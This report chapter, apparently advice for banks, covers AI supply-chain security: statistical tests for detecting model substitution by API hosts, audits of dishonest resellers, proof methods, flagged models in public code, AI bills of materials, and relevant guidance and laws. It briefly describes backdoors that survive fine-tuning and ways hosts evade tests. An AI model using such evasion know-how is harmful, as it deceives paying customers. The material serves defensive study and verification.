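The last row involves a trade-off. A bank that waits a week before every update avoids most malicious releases but stays exposed that week to flaws attackers already know about. For urgent security fixes, it can block access to the vulnerable function until it has checked the fix on an isolated machine and installed it, without waiting the full week.

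If a gateway is compromised, the bank has to assume the attacker has every key the gateway could read. It should cancel them all at the same time and create new ones on a clean machine because, as Aqua learned, one old key that still works may be enough to steal the replacements.

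## Checking which model an API is running

Even a well-protected gateway cannot show the bank which model answered its request. The reply contains text and a model name, and the host controls both. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe this problem as model substitution, in which a customer pays for one model and the host runs another. The substitute might be smaller, more heavily quantized or fine-tuned for a different purpose. A host can switch models to save money or because the right one is overloaded, and a wrong setting can have much the same effect.

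Many companies host the same open-weight models. *Token Arena* (2026) lists 19 endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 16 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The French government runs a site where people compare models, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some of the site's hosts may serve versions with 8 bits or fewer per weight without disclosing it.

Asking a model what it is, or which version it is, does not reliably identify it. Cai and colleagues got other models to answer that they were Llama by adding one line to the system prompt. When they asked models about their size or quantization, fewer than 5% of the answers were correct. The bank therefore has to identify the model by testing its outputs.

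### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models normally choose words partly at random, so even an unchanged model gives varying answers to the same prompt. A statistical test compares many answers at once:

1. The bank sends a set of prompts to the API, several times each.
2. It sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to a copy it trusts, such as the developer's published weights on its own machine.
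3. It calculates a distance between the two sets of answers.
4. It mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and calculates the distance again. A thousand repetitions show which distances chance alone produces.

If only 3 of the 1,000 random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

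MMD(P, Q) = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 × E[k(z, w)]

P is the trusted copy's distribution of answers to a prompt, and Q is the API's. The answers z and z′ are drawn independently from P, and w and w′ from Q. The kernel k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many pairs. The formula adds the similarity within P to the similarity within Q and subtracts twice the similarity between them, so it gives zero if P and Q are the same. Gao and colleagues' kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character.

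Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "approve" and "refer", and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they do not. The trusted copy returns "approve" 80% of the time and the API 50%. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability is 0.5 both for two answers from the API and for one answer from each. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

### What audits of hosts have found

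In the first large audit, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints offering four Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints differed from both the full-precision weights and the 16-bit version. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Amazon Bedrock's had the next most failures. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

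A failed test does not reveal the cause, which could be quantization, a hidden watermark or an error in how the host picks words. A pass is also limited evidence. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a known change, but it was much less likely to distinguish 16-bit weights from full precision. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

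Cai and colleagues found that classifiers trained to recognize a model's style could not distinguish original models from 8-bit copies better than chance. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy 77.84%.

A host can also substitute the model on only some requests. If it does so on a share ρ of them, the MMD falls to ρ² times its full value. In the example above, substituting the model on 20% of requests would reduce the MMD from 0.18 to 0.0072. Cai and colleagues found that at this share the test did no better than chance at detecting a quantized model.

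*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) presents a method for finding which known model an endpoint most resembles. The method sends prompts such as "Name a smell" and asks for a one-word answer. Most models answer "lavender", so a model that often answers "petrichor" stands out. Using forty answers, the method identified the right model among 94 in 92.5% of trials.

In October 2026 Parikh applied this method to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, for $7.20 in total. He found that 92 matched the advertised model. One served Google's Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick, and its bills showed Gemma's token counts. Another matched the advertised model with its reasoning turned off. The other two remain unresolved, and one of them belongs to the model's own developer.

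Parikh's results look much better than those of Gao and colleagues, but he was testing for a larger kind of change. When he compared the 96 endpoints with other hosts of the same model, 22 differed. Complete substitution therefore seems rare among these hosts, while smaller differences are common.

### Unofficial resellers

The risk is greater with resellers that do not disclose where they get their answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services used across 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of these services with a tool that identifies models from their answers, and 11 did not match the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

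The tool wrongly flagged about 3% of honest endpoints in a controlled test, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain 11 failures out of 24. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model from the same developer, which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute. Some resellers may have mislabeled their models.

Some APIs that passed the identity check still performed much worse than the official API. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

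Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays and found that answers differed from the official API's at seven of the ten cheapest and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The sample is so small that chance could explain the difference between the groups. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 results changed, so one audit is weak evidence of how a relay will behave later.

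### Watching token probabilities

A bank that has tested a host once also wants to know if the model changes later. A model assigns a probability to every possible token before choosing one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token alone.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token of output and compare average log probabilities from two periods:

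S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here n is the number of tokens compared, and a_i and b_i are token i's average log probabilities in the first and second periods. If three tokens' averages shift by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, S is 0.2. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They counted only large shifts that stood out from an endpoint's normal variation. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When they asked four companies about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

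Only 23% of reachable OpenRouter endpoints returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It finds prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the model noticeably changes how often each appears. The researchers demonstrated it on 131 endpoints, at one thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

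### Tests that developers publish for hosts

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to check hosts, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI released a test suite alongside its Kimi K2.6 model. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported strange benchmark scores, many of which came from incorrect settings for how the model chooses words.

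The suite first checks that the host enforces the right settings, then runs tests that expose particular faults. For example, a five-minute test covers reading text in images, and long mathematics problems can reveal memory errors and quantization damage that short questions miss. The full suite took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

Another part tests tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it sends a fixed set of prompts to the host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API. The score for deciding when to call a tool is

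F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the host also made. If the official API calls a tool on 100 prompts, and the host calls one on 80 of those prompts and 20 others, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8.

Honest hosts can struggle to score well on these test suites. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM to bring its results closer to those of Moonshot's API, which had made thousands of tool calls without a formatting error. The suites are good at finding such mistakes but weaker against fraud, because a host can recognize the published prompts.

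### Methods that need the host's cooperation

A host that wants to prove what it is running can keep a compact record of the model's intermediate values. In *TOPLOC* (2025), it works like this:

1. While the model answers, the host selects the largest values inside the network and their positions, and encodes them in a short record.
2. A checker with the same weights processes the prompt and the finished answer.
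3. The checker compares its own values with the record and allows for small rounding differences.

The checker already has the whole answer, so it does not need to generate it word by word. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) reports that the check is about 100 times faster than running the model again and requires 258 bytes of records for every 32 tokens. A 500-token loan summary would need about 4 KB.

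Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it has loaded, can also cover the weights. Cai and colleagues measured how much it slowed an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU. Throughput fell by 2.88% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.38% with one. The customer also needs a trustworthy hash of the right weights to compare with the report.

A cryptographic proof shows that a particular calculation was correct without revealing the weights. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* reports that one system, zkLLM, takes up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one machine would need almost three years to produce proofs for 100,000 loan summaries. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes committing to the weights and intermediate values in advance, so that a checker can verify a few short proofs without repeating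 the whole calculation.

| Method | Cost | Strength | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of intermediate values | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and a checker with the weights | Detects a changed model, prompt or precision | Host must add it to its serving software |
| Hardware attestation | About 3% of throughput under load in Cai and colleagues' test | Strong against software changes, but physical attacks can forge reports | Needs suitable chips and published hashes |
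| Cryptographic proof | Up to 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model | Strongest; does not depend on trusting the host or chipmaker | Too slow for ordinary services |

If the host will not cooperate, the bank can still spot-check an open-weight model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the tester has the API choose the most likely word every time, then replays the answer on a trusted copy of the model. The comparison allows for rounding differences, much like the check for hidden data in answers described earlier.

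### Why honest hosts fail and dishonest ones pass

A check that required an API's answers to match a reference copy's exactly would reject nearly every host. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several APIs with random word choice turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own machine. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of each group can affect rounding. A tiny rounding difference can change one word and therefore the rest of the answer.

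Changing a model's settings can also look like swapping the model. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time. It flagged the same model 8% of the time after a small change in randomness, but 61% of the time after a change in reasoning effort.

A host may also add its own instructions to every prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) detects this by calculating how many tokens a request should contain and comparing that with the number the API reports. According to Parikh, the study found that added instructions made Gao and colleagues' test reject models that were the ones advertised 67% of the time. A bank whose model fails the test should therefore compare the token counts before accusing the host.

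A dishonest host can send suspected tests to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. The bank can make its tests harder to recognize by mixing invented loan applications into its normal traffic, but the host could still use the cheaper model for a small share of requests.

### Closed models and pinned versions

The bank has no trusted copy of a closed model, but it can compare a reseller's API with the developer's own. *KBF* (2026) makes this comparison using factual questions near the limit of a model's knowledge. In tests, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an API with itself. If the bank doubts the developer's own API, it has no independent reference to compare it with.

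The bank can still check whether the API has changed since it approved the model. It would save the API's answers to a fixed set of prompts at approval, then send the same prompts regularly and compare the answers. This can reveal a change after the first test, but not whether the API was running the right model to begin with.

Many providers offer pinned versions, model names that should always refer to the same release. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that pinned versions can stay the same. They did find a change in GPT-4o on Azure, though new hardware or software could have caused it.

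As on the cloud services described earlier, answers can change while the model's name stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. The bank's contract should therefore specify whether pinning also covers precision, added instructions and safety filters, and require notice before any of them change. With enough notice, the bank can test the old and new versions side by side while both are available. It still has to rely on the provider for unannounced changes that its own tests don't detect.

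## What enterprises check, and what laws and audits require

A company can hash a model, verify its signature, scan its files and test the API that serves it. Companies rarely publish their procedures, so it is hard to tell how many do any of this. The best evidence comes from public code, which shows how programmers load models, and from government surveys.

### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied whether people used 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name and downloaded every file that contained it. They also looked for software packages from the same repositories, models fine-tuned from flagged ones, and applications hosted on Hugging Face that mentioned them.

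| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 new models with 22,963 downloads |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, appears in all four places. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications refer to it. Developers have fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those use safetensors. Activepieces, a program for automating office tasks, uses the model in its Hugging Face plugin and publishes container images that include the plugin's code. A firm that installs one of these images may therefore get code that loads a flagged model it did not choose.

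### How the study searched for safety checks

Nguyen and colleagues then examined what the code did with the models. They kept only Python files that were not tests, which left 1,156 files from 817 repositories. The analysis had four steps:

1. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same placeholder.
2. They converted each file into a graph of its operations, with links showing how data and decisions pass from one operation to the next.
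3. An algorithm searched these graphs for patterns that included the placeholder and occurred in many files.
4. They removed patterns that were part of larger ones, which reduced the number from 809 to 195, and sorted the rest by how the name reached the loading function.

Some programs passed the name directly to the function, while others stored it in a variable or sent it through their own function. Another group loaded the model only under certain conditions, such as when there was no copy on the disk. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin.

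The researchers also asked whether the code would expose users to the weakness the scanner had flagged. They examined 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model and judged 553 of them vulnerable. Of these, 533 involved pickle files. In 272 of those, the program used a function with no built-in safeguard, and in the other 261 the programmer had omitted or disabled a safeguard. Programmers had also switched on trust_remote_code in 48 places.

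### How far the conclusion holds

A scanner's flag often points to an unsafe format rather than an attack. In the Python files that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed, 237 models were flagged for unsafe loading and 59 for unsafe operations at runtime, but none for a backdoor.

The totals also include models that nobody uses for real work. The most mentioned model, with 976 occurrences in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The researchers excluded test files when they analyzed code patterns, but not from the headline figures.

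The figure of 553 out of 554 needs particular caution because the study counts a program as vulnerable if it loads a pickle file through PyTorch without explicitly requesting the weights-only mode. Recent versions of PyTorch use that mode by default, so the same line of code can be unsafe on an old installation and protected on a new one.

The finding that no pattern included a check is stronger, but the method could have missed some checks. The algorithm returned at most 50 patterns for each framework, so it could overlook a check that only a few programmers used. The researchers had also removed almost all text values from the graphs, apart from the model names. A commit identifier is a text value, so a program that pinned its model to an exact commit could look the same as one that did not. The study is good evidence that programmers do not commonly check hashes and signatures in public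 code, but weaker evidence about pinning.

Public code also includes student exercises and demonstrations. A bank's programs are usually private and may load models from an internal store of models that have already been checked. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that firms with private stores may behave differently. However, their search could not find model names that a program assembles while it runs, so they may have missed some use of flagged models.

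Arif and colleagues likewise write that people who share models on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle, though they give no count.

Tools such as npm audit and Dependabot warn programmers about software packages with known flaws, and lockfiles can record the expected hash of each package. Nguyen and colleagues find that equivalent tools for models are missing or immature. They suggest showing a warning when a program tries to download a flagged model. This could work well because many frameworks use the same few Hugging Face download functions.

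The bank doesn't have to wait for that. It can require every program to load models from its own store of approved copies, so that a programmer who forgets to check a hash does no harm.

### What surveys of firms show

The UK government's survey gives a better picture of ordinary firms than public code does. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is based on responses from 2,112 businesses, collected between August and December 2025. About 31% of the businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for managing AI risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

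The 24% figure could understate how common controls are among firms using AI, because it includes firms that were only considering AI and had little reason to have controls yet. It could also overstate how many firms check model files, because a firm could answer yes if it had only a written policy and never checked a file.

Other answers show how firms treat their suppliers.

| Practice | All businesses | Large businesses |
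|---|---|---|
| Review the security risks of immediate suppliers | 15% | 48% |
| Review risks in the wider supply chain | 6% | 24% |
| Require suppliers to hold a certificate or accreditation | 11% | 41% |
| Give security a large role when buying software | 22% | 69% |

Only 155 large businesses took part, so the survey's percentages could be off by about eight points. Even so, the difference between immediate suppliers and the wider supply chain is clear. Many attacks start further up the chain than the immediate supplier. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, for example, began with the Trivy scanner. A firm that had reviewed only LiteLLM might not have known about Trivy.

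The share of large businesses that require certificates rose from 21% to 41% in a year. But a review does not always change what a firm buys. One interviewee said their firm had bought a customer database that did not support multifactor login, even though the interviewee had raised the problem beforehand.

The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 executives, academics and public officials in 92 countries for its 2026 report. Nearly twice as many respondents as the year before said they had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, according to AB magazine. This suggests growing attention to the problem, but the respondents are not a representative sample of firms.

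Figures from companies that sell security products are less useful. VentureBeat cites a survey by Harness, a software company that sells tools for such problems, in which 62% of 500 security practitioners could not tell where their organization used language models. The same article cites IBM's finding that 97% of the organizations that had reported a breach of an AI model or application lacked access controls for AI. Only 13% of organizations had reported such a breach, so the finding does not show how common these controls are elsewhere.

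### AI bills of materials

To assess its suppliers, the bank first has to know what its AI systems contain. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were originally for ordinary software. CycloneDX is now an international standard, ECMA-424, according to Liu and Tsai.

A CycloneDX entry for a model can include its task, architecture, datasets, test results and known limitations. SPDX 3.0 has separate sections for AI models and datasets, with fields for training methods and the use of sensitive personal information. Both formats can record file hashes, licenses and links between components.

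The developer, the company that runs the training system, or the bank itself can issue the list, but none of them can confirm every entry alone.

| Entry | Who can supply it | How the bank can check it |
|---|---|---|
| File names and hashes | Anyone who has the files | Hash the files again |
| Original model | The person who fine-tuned or converted it | Compare the weights |
| Training data | The developer | Usually it cannot |
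| Software that runs the model | The developer or the bank | Inspect the installed packages |
| Test results and limitations | The developer | Repeat the tests |

An unsigned list proves little, because anyone who alters a model can also update its hashes in the list. Even in a signed list, the issuer can make false claims about the training data.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that makes such false claims harder. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and the training settings to a platform, which trains the model, records hashes during the process and issues a signed list. The engineer therefore can't train on one dataset and claim to have used another. Anyone who receives a file can upload it to the platform with the signed list to check whether they match.

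This approach relies on whoever operates the platform and protects its signing key. If the engineer submits poisoned data, the platform will record that data accurately and sign the result. The prototype also uses TensorFlow and handles only tables and images, so it could not produce a list for the bank's language model.

VentureBeat describes AI bills of materials as "forensics, not firewalls". Such a list of components would not have stopped the malicious versions of LiteLLM, but a bank with current lists could quickly have found every system that used those versions, including systems that had installed LiteLLM as part of another program. The lists may be incomplete. VentureBeat reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared 243 software component lists from 21 toolmakers and found large differences in the number of components listed for the same software.

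Nguyen and colleagues propose adding records of known flaws in models, like those that exist for software. If a researcher found a flaw in a base model, a tool could then warn everyone who used a model fine-tuned from it.

### Cisco's tool for tracing a model's ancestry

A model may be listed as based on Llama, and a bank may want to check this without trusting the publisher. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (April 30, 2026) describes a free tool for doing so. It can compare two models or search about 150 known base models for a model's closest relatives.

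According to Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, the tool works as follows:

1. It compares the models' configurations. If their architectures match closely enough, it reports a "Confirmed Match".
2. Otherwise it compares the weights in five ways. For example, it examines the small normalization layers, which change little during fine-tuning, and how similarly the two models represent the same words.
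3. It combines the results into one score.

The combined score is a weighted average:

S = Σ (w_i × s_i) / Σ w_i

Here s_i is the similarity in comparison i, and w_i is the weight Cisco gives it. If the tool cannot make a comparison, it omits that comparison from both sums. With only two comparisons, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and weights of 0.3 and 0.1 would give S = 0.8. The tool labels any score above 0.75 a high-confidence match.

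Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and it classified 107 of the 111 correctly. The four errors involved extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a four-layer one or replacing a model's vocabulary. But Cisco also used a set of 111 pairs to decide how much weight to give each comparison. If it was the same set, as seems likely, the tool may perform less well on other models.

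The first step is a more serious weakness because the tool could report a confirmed match based on the configuration file alone, and anyone can copy that file and train different weights to go with it. Cisco points out that a configuration cannot show whether someone copied the weights. The bank should therefore check the scores for the weights as well as the overall verdict.

Even a correct match would not show that a model is safe, because a backdoored version of Llama is still descended from Llama. The tool is more useful for finding undisclosed copies, checking license conditions and identifying which of the bank's models may share a newly discovered fault. It needs the weights, so the bank cannot use it on a closed model behind an API.

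### Government guidance

In March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on the AI supply chain, revising an earlier publication. The US participant, the National Security Agency (NSA), dates the document March 13.

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* contains the full text. It advises organizations to do the following:

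- require bills of materials for both AI and software;
- check hashes and signatures, and use file formats that cannot run code;
- test each new version of a model before using it, and keep a register of approved versions;
- isolate data from outside sources until someone has checked it;
- plan in advance how to respond to an attack on a supplier.

The guidance would address many of the failures in this field, but it is voluntary. It is also too optimistic about fine-tuning, which it lists as an effective way to reduce the risk from malicious changes. As described earlier, further training often leaves backdoors in place and can even activate them.

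The US cybersecurity agency CISA is not listed as a partner in the March document, but it took part in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA issued in April 2024. The NSA's May 2025 guidance on AI data builds on that publication, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The guidance covers the data that organizations use to train, test and operate AI systems (NSA, 2025).

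The March guidance classifies its risks using a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework helps organizations manage AI risks, including those from other companies' components. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify that companies follow it.

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. This includes protecting the weights from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce this duty, including by demanding documents and information from developers and fining them.

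The law does not define "adequate" in terms of RAND's security levels or any similar scale. The safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. Developers who sign the Code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The bank should also ask a developer this question, although the full answer may go only to the Commission.

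The act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess whether a person qualifies for credit. The bank's loan summaries could fall under these rules if they influence such decisions. Providers must protect high-risk systems against attacks such as data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The EU postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for credit systems, so VentureBeat's date of August 2, 2027 for full compliance is out of date for these systems.

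A bank that builds its own credit system around a downloaded model is likely to be the provider and has to meet the security requirements itself. If it buys a finished system instead, the seller has to meet most of those requirements, but the bank still has to follow the instructions, supervise the system's use and keep logs.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit would help the bank only if it covered the security of the weights or the service, and only if the bank could see the findings.

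| Law | Start | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| EU cybersecurity duty for the most capable models | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | The weights, and the public if theft would be dangerous |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The public |
| EU duties for high-risk credit systems | December 2, 2027 | Loan applicants |
| Illinois audits | 2028 | Mainly the public |

None of these laws is mainly about keeping the bank's prompts secret. Data protection and banking laws cover the loan files whether or not the bank uses AI. The EU AI Act does not specifically require developers to sign their models or banks to check hashes.

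### What certificates and contracts add

A supplier may offer a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate as evidence of good security. A SOC 2 audit always covers security, while availability, confidentiality, accurate processing and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, so it is stronger evidence.

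An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that an organization has a system for managing information security, including regular risk assessments and reviews. ISO 42001 applies a similar approach to managing AI. Like SOC reports, these certificates may cover only some of an organization's services.

These audits do not normally search a model for backdoors or confirm that an API is running the advertised model. A SOC 2 report can also exclude the supplier's own suppliers, so a gateway company could have a good report that does not cover the cloud company storing its keys. The bank should also read the report's exceptions, which describe the controls that failed.

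A contract can cover some of what the audit leaves out. The March guidance suggests restricting training on customers' data, specifying where data is stored, and granting audit rights. It also recommends rules for keeping the service running and dividing responsibility for security. VentureBeat adds bills of materials, information about model versions, and deadlines for reporting incidents.

These terms give the bank a right to information or compensation, but they do not prevent an attack. A large cloud company may also refuse to let each customer inspect its data centers, and instead offer an independent auditor's report. The bank could then ask for the auditor to test the controls that matter most to the bank, such as deletion of stored prompts.

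### How far firms use the main controls

In the table, "common" means common among large businesses, and "little used" means the control exists but evidence suggests few organizations have adopted it.

| Control | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security for the most capable models' weights | Required in the EU | The EU AI Act, which sets no fixed level |
| Protection of credit systems against tampering | Required in the EU from December 2027 | The EU AI Act |
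| Multifactor login | Common | 90% of large UK businesses, according to DSIT |
| Reviews of immediate suppliers | Fairly common | 48% of large UK businesses, according to DSIT |
| Security practices specific to AI | Little used | 24% of UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI, according to DSIT |
| Checks of hashes or signatures before loading | Little used | No recurring pattern in the public code that Nguyen and colleagues studied |
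| AI bills of materials | Little used | NCSC-NZ describes them as emerging; no reliable count |
| Records that allow an exact rebuild of a converted model | Absent | None of 198 popular repositories met Liu and Tsai's requirements |
| Automatic warnings when a program loads a flagged model | Absent | Nguyen and colleagues found no such mechanism |
| Tool calls signed by the model's provider | Absent | Crosley found no major provider that signs them |
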